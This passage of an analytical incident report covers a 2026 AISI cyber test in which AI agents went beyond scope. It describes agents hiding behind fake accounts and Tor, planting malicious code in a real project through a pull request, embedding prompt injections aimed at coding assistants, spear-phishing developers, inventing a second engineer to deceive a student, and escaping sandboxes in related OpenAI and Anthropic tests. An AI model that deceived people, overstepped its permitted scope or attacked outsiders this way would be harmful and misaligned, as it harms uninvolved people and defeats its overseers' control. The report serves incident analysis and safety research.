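AISI's summary describes the 19 cases as "distinct actions beyond the scope of the testing parameters". The entries for the supply-chain run give a better idea of what "distinct" meant in practice. A reader listed them in the comments on Schneier's post, using the technical report's own numbering:

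- gathering public information about the maintainers
- concealing its identity with fake accounts, Tor and a proxy
- the supply-chain attack itself, in several stages
- a prompt injection hidden in a bug report
- a second hidden prompt injection
- setting up a way to send email without an account
- spear-phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person

Hyrax, a software vendor, also gives seven as the total for this run.

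Each counted action is closer to a tactic than to a single step. The three versions of the malicious code seem to fall under the one supply-chain attack, and the five file transfers probably fall under spear-phishing. But AISI counted the two prompt injections separately, so the count isn't strictly one per tactic. It also counted looking people up online, which would have been unremarkable on its own.

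The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents did. Eight Mythos 5 runs share the ten actions outside the supply-chain run, and each had at least one, so none can have had more than three, even the run in which the agent created 145 GitHub repositories. At least six of the eight had exactly one.

| Model and runs | Actions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, supply-chain run | 7 | The seven entries listed above |
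| Mythos 5, eight other runs | 10 | Included exposing attack tools through public tunnels (four runs), and leaking and reusing GitHub credentials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one run | 2 | Used leaked credentials, registered with DNS and tunnelling companies, and exposed a malicious DNS server |
| Five other models, 44 runs | 0 | None found |

The supply-chain run accounted for seven of the 19 actions, more than any other run, but the remaining 12 came from other runs. AISI writes that the 19 cases "primarily arose from a single sustained line of activity by one agent", with "a handful" elsewhere. That fairly describes where the most serious behaviour happened, but not how the actions were distributed across runs.

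AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Willison mistakenly calls them "reported incidents". The AI Incident Database files all of them as one incident.

### Severity and scope

AISI assessed each action for its potential to cause real-world harm and rated the supply-chain run the most severe. Judging the actions by potential harm makes sense here because some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's restraint.

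The GPT-5.6 Sol run, for example, would have scored close to zero on a scale based on results. According to iTnews, the agent got past four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six companies that provide tunnels or DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. It then exposed a malicious DNS server to the internet. The attack failed only because the server was listening on a non-standard port, a numbered channel that no ordinary DNS software would have tried.

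However, the agent had built that server to exploit a known flaw in the range's own target machine, so one sentence in AISI's summary looks too broad. It says that in all 10 runs an agent took action on the live internet "targeting real people and organisations". The technical report, as Willison quotes it, says only that the 19 instances include "cases that targeted real people and organisations". Scientific American also writes, more carefully, that the actions fell outside the intended scope of the test. The Sol agent defeated real companies' sign-up checks as a means of reaching the range, whereas the agent in the supply-chain run was trying to deceive the maintainer.

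Schneier raises a different problem with the count. He read the prompt in AISI's technical report and concluded that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them. AISI did measure the agents against its intended scope, which was narrower than the written one. Schneier's objection is reasonable for the milder cases, such as opening a tunnel to reach a machine inside the range. It is less convincing for the supply-chain run, because a stranger's software project was not on the list of networks in scope.

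### How often it happened

The share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is a better measure than the average number of actions per run, because it depends less on any single run. Leaving out the supply-chain run lowers the average from 0.16 (19 actions in 122 runs) to 0.10, but lowers the share only from 8.2% to 7.4%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval (own calculation) |
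|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4 to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14.4% |

The counts are AISI's, but the intervals are not. A 95% Wilson interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count, and if someone repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals worked out this way would contain the true rate. For a proportion *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

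(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson method works well for small counts. When the count is zero, its upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For the five other models, which had 44 clean runs, that is 3.84 divided by 47.84, or 8.0%. The simplest textbook formula would give an interval from 0 to 0%, wrongly implying that those runs had proved the behaviour impossible.

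The figure for all seven models is the one most people quote, but it is the least informative because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. It would have been lower if AISI had tested Mythos 5 less. AISI's statement that the "overwhelming majority" of runs proceeded as intended is true of the whole exercise, where 112 of 122 did, but it would overstate the result for Mythos 5 alone, where 34 of 43 did.

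Mythos 5 looks more prone to going out of scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. Their intervals overlap slightly, between 11.4 and 14.5%, but if the two models were equally prone to it, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, also calculated for this report). Only one Sol run went out of scope, which is too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

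The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged fewer than nine runs each. For a single model with nine clean runs, the upper limit on the true rate is 30%, so any one of them could have had a rate as high as the one AISI observed for Mythos 5. Together they appear to have behaved better, but it is hard to tell why without knowing which models they were. A less capable model might stay in scope because its training restrains it, or because it never gets far enough to try anything else.

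### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These calculations assume that the runs were independent and that each run of a given model had the same chance of going wrong, but neither was true in July.

Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so one run could change what happened in another. iTnews reports that a Mythos 5 agent leaked its credentials deliberately so that other agents could use them. Pignati writes that the agent put them online as part of its own command-and-control set-up, which an attacker uses to send orders to machines it has taken over. Other agents used the account in either case, so the difference doesn't matter for the statistics. Some thought they had found a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised another copy of themselves. Because one agent had asked the others to share their solutions, a later run could in principle have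 begun with the answer.

Without the leaked token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have finished its 35 runs with no unsanctioned actions. The interval would then have been 0 to 9.9%.

It's unclear how many of the nine Mythos 5 runs the shared account influenced. The account can't explain all nine, because iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently exposed attack tools through tunnelling services. But the 43 runs were still partly connected, so they provide less information than 43 separate runs would, and the interval understates the uncertainty in the 20.9% rate.

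The runs also differed in their task, because they covered two ranges. According to Pignati, the agent starts inside the target network on DL-v1 but first has to find a way in on DL-v2. AISI's summary obscures this difference by saying that AISI "ran this challenge 122 times", though it later mentions the two ranges, and the technical report refers to "two of AISI's cyber challenges". Agents could solve both without using the open internet, at least with the right instructions, but in several runs the misconfigured prompt ruled out the intended way in.

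The difficulty of the challenges probably affected the rate considerably. According to the reader on Schneier's blog, Mythos 5 didn't capture the flag in any run where it took unsanctioned actions. This fits the idea that agents look outside the range when they are stuck, but doesn't prove it. An agent that uses its budget on a stranger's software project has less left for the challenge, and AISI's shutdown cut some attempts short. If being stuck was an important cause, the 20.9% partly reflects how many hard or impossible runs AISI gave the model.

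Separate rates for each range, with and without the faulty prompt, would be more useful than one average, but very imprecise. Splitting 43 runs four ways leaves about 11 in each group, and two bad runs out of 11 would give an interval from about 5% to 48%.

AISI rightly cautions that it observed "a small number of events under very specific conditions" and can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 "frequently attacks" in later simulations, but this doesn't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere either, because they built those simulations around the situation in which the model had already misbehaved.

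### The search of past transcripts

The July review couldn't show whether agents had done something similar before without triggering an alert. In August, AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for comparable behaviour "that may have gone unnoticed". iTnews and Pignati report that it had by then scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing nearly four million messages.

AISI does not appear to have published the result of its search. None of the posts listed on its blog in late November is about the outcome. Later posts cover its security changes, the October investigation and Transect, a new tool for following an agent's work through a transcript. AISI may still have been working on the search, since both August accounts give the 40,000 as the total "so far".

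AISI's July post on cheating described an earlier attempt to break into AISI's own systems, so a complete search should find at least that one related case. It is unclear whether there were others, particularly any that involved strangers.

If AISI found few or no new cases in the 40,000 past transcripts, that would be weak evidence about long hacking runs in which a capable model had open internet access, because the transcripts may not include many of those. They average about 100 messages each, against about 1,700 in the July exercise, so most of the older runs were probably far shorter and left less time for anything like the supply-chain attack. Agents in tests outside hacking, where AISI already had network controls, would also have had much less opportunity to reach anyone.

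The search also depends more on software than the July review did. Reading four million messages at ten seconds each would take about 11,000 hours, so people can only have checked a small fraction. A scanner looking for fake accounts and malicious pull requests could easily miss an agent that went out of scope in some other way. AISI could test for this by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

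An outside reviewer could do the same. After separate incidents in other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of those incidents. AISI also planned a METR review of its incident, but in August the two were still working out what the review would cover.

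## Whether anyone was harmed

On 4 August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". Probably nobody suffered serious harm, but AISI could not search some of the places where harm was most likely to turn up. Its transcripts recorded nearly everything its agents did, but much less about how those actions affected others.

### What AISI could and couldn't check

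AISI hedged similarly elsewhere in August. In the technical report, as Willison quotes it, AISI wrote that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". Out-Law News, run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that AISI was "not aware" of any. Both statements allow for harm that nobody had yet noticed or reported. By 23 October, AISI had dropped the caveat and wrote that "no real-world harm was caused".

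Some extra confidence was reasonable by October, because anyone who had found malware on their computer had had nearly three months to come forward. But the investigation AISI published that month was about why the model behaved as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues worked from transcripts and simulations, which can't show what happened on other people's computers, so the August wording describes the evidence better.

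The lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only to the extent that AISI could have detected harm. An infection during the run would probably have left traces in the transcript, because much of the malicious code would have reported back to the agent or let it send commands. For example, AISI could describe in some detail what the agent did after Demir, the student who found the malware, ran it in a container.

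AISI lost that source of evidence on 28 July, when it isolated the test machines. If someone opened an infected file the next day, the malware might have tried to contact a machine that AISI had already cut off. AISI would then have learned of it only if the person noticed and reported it. AISI had sent warnings, but it could not find out whether the two developers had opened the files that the agent sent them, and it had no right to inspect their computers.

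Asking people is also an imperfect way to detect software built to go unnoticed. Gooding writes that one version of the code downloaded another script while making the installation look successful. A user with that version on their machine could honestly have told AISI that nothing was wrong.

Another gap is whether anyone copied what the agents published. Anyone can download the code in a public pull request before the maintainer accepts it, and the agents had published plenty of other material on GitHub. Deleting the originals doesn't remove existing copies. GitHub's download counts for files attached to software releases could have helped here, but AISI's August post didn't include any.

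Given these gaps, a small infection could have gone unnoticed more easily than a large one. The code never got into a release of the targeted program, so it could not have reached many people at once that way.

### What did happen to people outside the test

AISI also said in August that some actions "had a limited real-world effect, but in contained circumstances". Chaos Labs distinguishes more sharply between real-world effects and harm. It reads AISI as having found no downstream harm, which is compatible with the agents having created real accounts and run code on other people's systems.

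Two developers received deceptive messages sent under fake identities. At least one message seems to have been tailored to its recipient, which bulk spam usually isn't. A reader who summarised the technical report on Schneier's blog noted that an agent signed off in Danish to a maintainer who spoke the language. Neither developer has publicly described the messages in a way that would show how convincing they were.

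The effect on Demir is much better documented. His interview with Reuters, which Carrier Management ran, shows that the agent's two accounts made him doubt a correct judgement. Had he backed down, the maintainer would have lost the warning, and Demir might have apologised to the agent even though he was right about it.

Demir's test of the code also gave the agent its only known access to an outsider's computer in the supply-chain run. Chaos Labs reports that the agent briefly had root-level execution inside the container, so it could run any command there. It explored the container, tried to keep its access, and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered none. AISI found no sign that it got out of the container into the rest of Demir's machine.

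GitHub bore most of the remaining effects, since the agents had broken its terms of service and run code in the containers of its update tool, Dependabot. That is a nuisance for a company of GitHub's size, but GitHub, like Demir, hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

Anthropic was blunter than AISI in October, writing that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations". This doesn't contradict AISI, because a person can be affected without being harmed. "Impacted" is a fair word for what happened to Demir, but it is hard to see much impact on anyone in those of the nine Mythos 5 runs where the agent did nothing worse than open a tunnel through a commercial service.

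The OECD catalogue entry *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) classes the event as one in which an AI system caused harm, and identifies the harm as the attempt to introduce malicious code. By that definition every attempted attack is harmful, so the label doesn't show whether this one hurt anybody. An AI system generated the entry's text, which the OECD does not present as its official view and which wrongly describes the British laboratory as the AI's developer.

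AISI did not define "real-world harm" in its August post. It seems to have meant things like compromised computers and stolen data, and on that reading its finding of no harm holds up reasonably well. On a broader reading, the finding is not quite accurate. A government body's test did a student a small harm by leading an agent to lie to him, without his knowledge or consent, for long enough to make him doubt himself.

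### What stopped the attack

Demir's suspicion probably did the most to prevent harm. The published accounts give no sign that anyone else objected to the pull request before he did. The maintainer then sided with him and refused the change. The agent never obtained the credentials to merge it itself, so the refusal ended that line of attack.

Demir ran the code in isolation, which limited the damage while he found out what it did. If he had run it directly on his computer, the agent might have reached his files and any GitHub login stored there. His login wouldn't normally have let the agent merge code into someone else's project, but it would have given it a real person's account, with a real history, to use in place of the invented "Lena Brandt". Containers protected GitHub's update service in the same way.

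GitHub's account checks did less to keep the agent out, since it got past them with a proxy, but they may have accidentally helped AISI discover the run sooner. Without the checks, the agent would have had less reason to try Tor, and AISI might not have learned of the run for some time.

Some of the agents' failures had nothing to do with safeguards. The reader on Schneier's blog lists running out of tokens as one reason the misbehaving Mythos 5 agents never captured a flag. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent's malicious server failed because of the port it used. Neither failure would offer much reassurance if the test were repeated with a larger token budget or a more careful agent.

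### If the maintainer had accepted the change

AISI wrote that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The pull request is the best test of this claim, since the accounts describe the code in enough detail to work out roughly what merging it would have done.

Merging the code would have exposed the project's developers immediately, and ordinary users once the maintainer published a release. The project's automated tests might not have caught it because, according to The Hacker News, the code checked where it was running and tried to stay inactive on the servers that run such tests.

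The consequences would then have depended on when the code was merged. The last version would not have worked outside AISI's range. The danger to strangers was therefore greatest early on, when a maintainer who trusted the bug fix could have merged it before people objected and the agent rewrote its code.

AISI's shutdown would have stopped the agent from choosing what to do with an infected computer, but would not have removed the malware. Someone would have had to withdraw the release, find the people who had installed it and persuade them to clean their machines.

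A separate Anthropic test gives some idea of what the model's malware does when no maintainer has to approve it. Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, and Gooding reports that it ran on 15 real systems and extracted credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. These results can't be used to estimate the scale of harm in the AISI case, because the two pieces of software would have had different users, but they are evidence against the idea that the code in that case would have been harmless.

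Reuters compares the attempt with NotPetya, which paralysed Ukrainian institutions in 2017, and with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Both were supply-chain attacks, so the comparison is useful mainly for explaining the method. The agent chose a network-scanning program called myNetwork because of a coincidence of names, not because important organisations depended on it. Without a figure for its users, the likely number of victims cannot be estimated, and it may well have been small.

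The pull request came close to causing harm, but it is harder to confirm that "several cases" did. The developers may have deleted the emailed files unread or come close to opening them. The hidden text aimed at coding assistants would have mattered only if the maintainer had asked an assistant to read the bug report and the assistant had followed the instructions. In GitHub's update service, a technical barrier held, and human vigilance played little part.

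### Whom AISI told

The timing of AISI's warnings matters because the developers would not have known to look for malware before then. AISI has not published a date for each warning, but its 4 August post describes the warnings to the affected GitHub users in the past tense, so AISI presumably sent them within a week of the alert.

AISI notified both Demir and the maintainer, according to SC Media, and Reuters reports that Demir was shocked to learn his opponent was an AI agent. AISI considerately left both names out of its public account, but this meant Demir got no public credit until Reuters told his story on 20 August.

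The reader on Schneier's blog says that AISI also "promptly" involved GC3, which coordinates the UK government's response to cyber incidents, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the whole country on them. The reader also lists CAISI (AISI's US government counterpart), GitHub and the two model developers, but no police force.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The Record asked the Cabinet Office about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and whether any of those affected were considering legal action. It had received no reply to either question when it published.

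A person commits the Act's basic offence, unauthorised access, by causing a computer to perform a function with the intention of getting into a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers acts that the person knows are unauthorised and that are intended to impair a computer or are reckless about impairing one. The basic offence does not require any damage, so AISI's no-harm finding wouldn't settle whether an offence was committed.

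The main obstacle to applying the Act here is proving knowledge. An AI model is not a person in law, so any case would have to be against the people who ran it or their employer. The staff started the agents so that they would break into computers, but they intended the targets to be AISI's own. On the published facts, they learned on the morning of 28 July that an agent had targeted outsiders, and they stopped it within the hour. Leaving the internet open may have been careless, but that would not show that they knew an agent was breaking in somewhere. A prosecution under the Act therefore looks unlikely, although no court has yet worked through how these rules apply to an agent that picks its own targets.

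A civil claim for negligence would require a recognised loss, but not proof of that knowledge. Neither Demir nor GitHub has described such a loss. American law might also apply, since GitHub is a US company and Demir studies in Texas.

The responses Reuters later gathered don't answer The Record's questions. AISI referred Reuters to its report and declined to comment further. GitHub mentioned only its own policies. Demir didn't talk about suing anyone. He said the experience had made him more sympathetic to the view that AI companies should be more cautious: "They need to understand it better, rather than improving it further."

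## 4 August: the first public report and the response to it

On Tuesday 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI published a technical report and a blog post summarising the incident. The report, which is 35 pages long according to Pinsent Masons, contains tables of the unsanctioned actions, a timeline of the worst run, and the exact prompt AISI gave the agents.

AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear this clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". But it cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions, and had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It also couldn't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, because the analysis so far gave "a mixed picture".

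AISI gave itself too much credit when it wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", found "in a controlled evaluation". The exercise was designed to compare two cyber ranges, not to test whether agents would deceive strangers. AISI learned that they would because general security software flagged unusual traffic. "Controlled" is also a strange word for a test in which, as AISI wrote in the same post, human vigilance had sometimes made the difference between failure and success.

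The post ended with advice that other organisations should get the basics of security right, take care with code from outsiders, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. The advice about outside code is the most relevant, since that sort of care defeated the malicious pull request.

### Persistence and the prompt error

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the challenge. They kept looking for a way through, and some of the routes they found involved tricking people, although nobody had told them to. Their actions fit this explanation. The supply-chain attack was a mistaken attempt to get into the range, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent was also trying to get in. According to OpenAI, that agent used the leaked GitHub token partly to check whether a machine in the range was regularly contacting GitHub or another update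 service.

Persistence can't be the whole cause, because all seven models faced hard tasks and most runs stayed in scope. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, while five of the other models never did. Something about Mythos 5 must have made it more willing to target outsiders, or better at it.

Anthropic suspects that training is partly responsible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it wrote that training tasks contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour if a model can cheat on them, or can't solve them without cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. It then put the model through simulated hacking tests, some of which drew on the AISI incident, with another language model making up the result of each command. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox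 and attack simulated outsiders. It behaved worse than it had before the extra training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The experiment is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused it in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 isn't a public model, and Anthropic had tried to keep such tasks out of its training. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

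AISI had also accidentally made the task harder by giving some agents on DL-v2 the prompt for DL-v1. An agent that believed that prompt would conclude that it couldn't reach the flag without breaking a rule, and AISI says this happened in a number of runs.

Some agents with correct instructions also overstepped, so the prompt error wasn't necessary for the behaviour, though it may have made overstepping more likely or more serious. The two most serious Mythos 5 runs both had the wrong prompt, which is consistent with such an effect, but two runs are too few to establish it.

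AISI's error also does not explain why the agent in the supply-chain run attacked a real developer. The entry point that AISI had wrongly excluded was part of the simulation, so attacking it would have hurt nobody. An agent that thought it had to break some rule could have attacked that entry point, or stopped and reported that the task looked impossible.

Anthropic later gave several models a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same task, so the difference must come from the models. Even 30% is high, which is a good reason for testers to check that their tasks have a permitted solution.

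### Open internet, missing instructions and missing filters

The agents could reach real people because they had open internet access, which was the cause most directly under AISI's control. On a closed network, an agent with the same faulty prompt and disposition would have had to find a way out before it could bother anyone. The lack of purpose-built monitoring allowed the misbehaviour to go on for days, though it didn't prompt any agent to misbehave.

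Chaos Labs describes the prompt as "the only primary boundary" on the agents' behaviour, because AISI had no separate model to approve or block individual actions. This description leaves out the restraint that developers train into their models, which sometimes held Mythos 5 back. The point still matters, because several of the prompts in the test were wrong.

The next cause AISI identified was that it hadn't told the agents how to use the internet or instructed them to avoid social engineering. It had told them which networks they could attack, whereas none of the prompts in the separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer specified which systems were in scope. Agents overstepped in both cases, so a list of permitted targets is evidently not enough to prevent this.

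Anthropic thinks explicit limits help, and it now asks outside testers to write them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions of the set-up. It has some evidence that whether models have permission affects what they do. When it replayed parts of an attack by an older model, Opus 4.7, and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

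Mythos 5 may be harder to restrain. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked in simulations even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI could easily have added an instruction not to deceive anyone, which might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but AISI couldn't have relied on it.

Pinsent Masons counts five possible factors in the technical report, including the disabled cyber classifiers. AISI's summary mentions the classifiers only as part of the set-up, not as a cause. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, including Mythos 5's upload of malware to PyPI. They might well have stopped the agent at AISI too, so their absence probably belongs on the list of causes. But they would also have blocked much of the hacking that AISI wanted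 to measure, so disabling them is easier to justify than leaving internet access open.

### What AISI promised

AISI promised three changes:

- **Tighter control of internet access.** AISI would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. Staff would have to justify internet access each time, and it would no longer be the default.
- **Real-time monitoring.** AISI would introduce monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block out-of-scope actions.
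- **Safer test design.** AISI would assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and would limit in advance how far it could get. It would also check that each task was correctly specified and that an agent could solve it by the intended route.

The change in test design matters most, because tests will no longer rely on a model's training to keep it within bounds. AISI is partly promising to follow its own advice, since its sandboxing guidelines already recommended fitting the sandbox to the test.

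AISI did not promise to add rules about internet use or social engineering to its prompts, although it had named the lack of such rules as a cause. It gave no dates for the changes and did not report on its progress until October.

### Critics and AISI's answers

Willison, writing the day after publication, was unsurprised that the agents had attacked real targets. AISI wrote that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Both views have some merit. AISI had seen models go out of scope before, but this time an agent invented a second engineer to vouch for its malware, which is much stranger than attacking the wrong machine.

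But AISI had also had a warning four days before it started a cyber test with open internet access on 25 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was about to test, as one of the models involved. Anthropic responded by searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day when it found signs of a similar problem.

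AISI has a partial excuse, which is that OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment. It may therefore have taken the disclosure as a lesson about sandbox security, which was not a weak point in its own set-up. But the disclosure also showed that a model could attack an uninvolved company to do well in a test. That should have led AISI to reconsider the open connection, at least until it knew more.

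AISI's defence that its settings were common practice is only partly convincing. Testers routinely switch off the classifiers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in the tests that went wrong, but open internet access seems to have been less common. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), most of the company's cyber tests have no internet connection. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents off the open internet. AISI's admission that it had been too slow to revisit the risk is a better answer to Willison than its appeal to common practice.

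Schneier wrote about the incident on 21 August as the latest in a series. He called the pattern "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded rather than as intended. He also credited AISI for publishing the prompt, which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on AISI's account of what the agents had been told.

The genie comparison suits the faulty prompt well, because the main agent seems to have treated the wrongly excluded entry point as off limits while attacking a developer the prompt didn't mention. But AISI needed more than a better-worded prompt. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, a model that is better at achieving goals is also better at exploiting gaps in how people specify them. AISI's plan to limit what an agent can do, whatever the prompt says, is a reasonable response.

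Another reader asked what gives testers the right to carry out cyberattacks on other people. AISI knowingly connected hacking agents to the internet, whose users hadn't agreed to take part, though it didn't intend to attack anyone. In its post, AISI explained why realistic tests benefit from internet access, but not why outsiders should bear the risk. The closest it came to an answer was its promise to justify such access in future.

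Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspect the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This makes little sense for AISI, which has no model to sell and was reporting its own mistakes. Demir's account and the archived GitHub messages also support AISI's version of events.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published its response on the same day as AISI's report. It said AISI had told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before the public report. A reader who summarised the technical report on Schneier's blog wrote that AISI brought in the model developers "promptly", which is hard to reconcile with that date unless AISI had contacted OpenAI earlier without giving details. AISI may have wanted to finish its review first, but an earlier warning could have helped the other partners testing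 OpenAI's models.

OpenAI didn't criticise AISI. It promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on monitoring and incident reporting. It had a second reason for the review. On 29 July, the security company Irregular had told it about another test, in which a model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

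Anthropic gave its fullest response on 31 August and accepted some of the blame. It described the summer's incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two problems in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This diagnosis was fuller than AISI's earlier in August, which mostly covered the test set-up and the agents' persistence.

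Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them under new rules by the end of August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules. The default is a sealed sandbox with no internet access. Testers should let the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test starts. They should also confirm that the challenge is solvable and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. AISI's July exercise would have fallen short in at least three ways, because it allowed open internet access, used unsolvable prompts and lacked the required monitoring.

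The next day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and similar American organisations got access. ITPro links the decision to fears of growing protectionism among US developers. Without better evidence, the timing isn't enough to treat the decision as a response to the July incident or a sign that Anthropic had lost confidence in AISI.

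### Ministers and Parliament

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, made the sharpest comment from inside government. UKTN (2026) quotes him as saying that developers and users of AI need strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". He was talking about the recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in general, but his criticism closely fits AISI's test because AISI had only after-the-fact detection.

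The politicians said less about AISI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), published on 6 August, links the incident to a debate about whether developers should be legally required to submit new models for testing. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. That was more than two weeks before AISI's tests began, so it can't show how he reacted to them.

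A legal duty wouldn't have prevented this incident, which happened during the kind of testing that the law would require. If anything, it would make the safety of AISI's own tests more important, because AISI or similar bodies would presumably run more of them. eWeek asks whether such a law should cover only the model or also the tools, credentials and network access that turn it into an agent, which is a useful question because network access made a great deal of difference in July.

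Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI safety on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked four questions about the Hugging Face breach, including whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She didn't mention AISI's incident, although it had been public for a month.

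This omission is surprising because AISI is part of the British government and answers to ministers, while the committee can do little about an American company's internal tests. Onwurah's question about reporting rules would have been worth asking about AISI, which had largely been left to decide what to publish and when.

By October, Narayan was speaking more directly about the problem. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that Narayan wanted people to do more about unauthorised activity by AI agents.

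### How the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents compare

Scientific American placed AISI's report in "a run of recent incidents", and AISI made the same connection. It wrote that harm can come from capable agents in a research setting as well as from people who misuse public models. The incidents came to light in quite different ways.

| Incident | Was internet access intended? | Who noticed | Time before the tester noticed | When the public heard |
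|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | AISI's security monitoring | Two to three and a half days | 4 August, a week after the alert |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, agents exploited an unknown software flaw | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI's monitoring noticed related activity on its own systems | 11 days from the agents reaching the internet to the 19 July alert | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
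| Anthropic, first three | No, a misconfiguration left it open | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About three to four months for the earliest | 30 July, six days after Anthropic had identified all three |
| Anthropic, fourth | No, a misconfiguration left it open | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months | 9 September |

AISI acted faster than Anthropic. It stopped its agents after they had been active for days, whereas some of Anthropic's had finished months before anyone looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything either. AISI's speed was partly luck, because its main agent happened to use Tor.

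OpenAI was slower to discover its incident despite having received alerts. It wrote in its later technical report that, around 26 May, one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised server offline, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

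AISI did much better than OpenAI at this stage, shutting everything down within an hour of a single alert. Its decision was easier because its staff could see a malicious pull request on a stranger's project, while OpenAI's staff in June had seen only activity inside the company's own network. Knowing how badly things had gone at OpenAI also helped AISI.

A search of old transcripts can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. It covered about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, but overlooked another set of runs that also had access. That set included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September.

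OpenAI was the quickest to go public, two days after its 19 July alert and one day after it connected its agents with the break-in. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, so OpenAI could hardly have waited long. AISI went public after a week and immediately published its prompt and a detailed technical report.

AISI's caution about what the model believed has also proved better justified than Anthropic's early confidence. On 30 July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently thought their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements of their beliefs.

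## August to October: withdrawing internet access and restarting the tests

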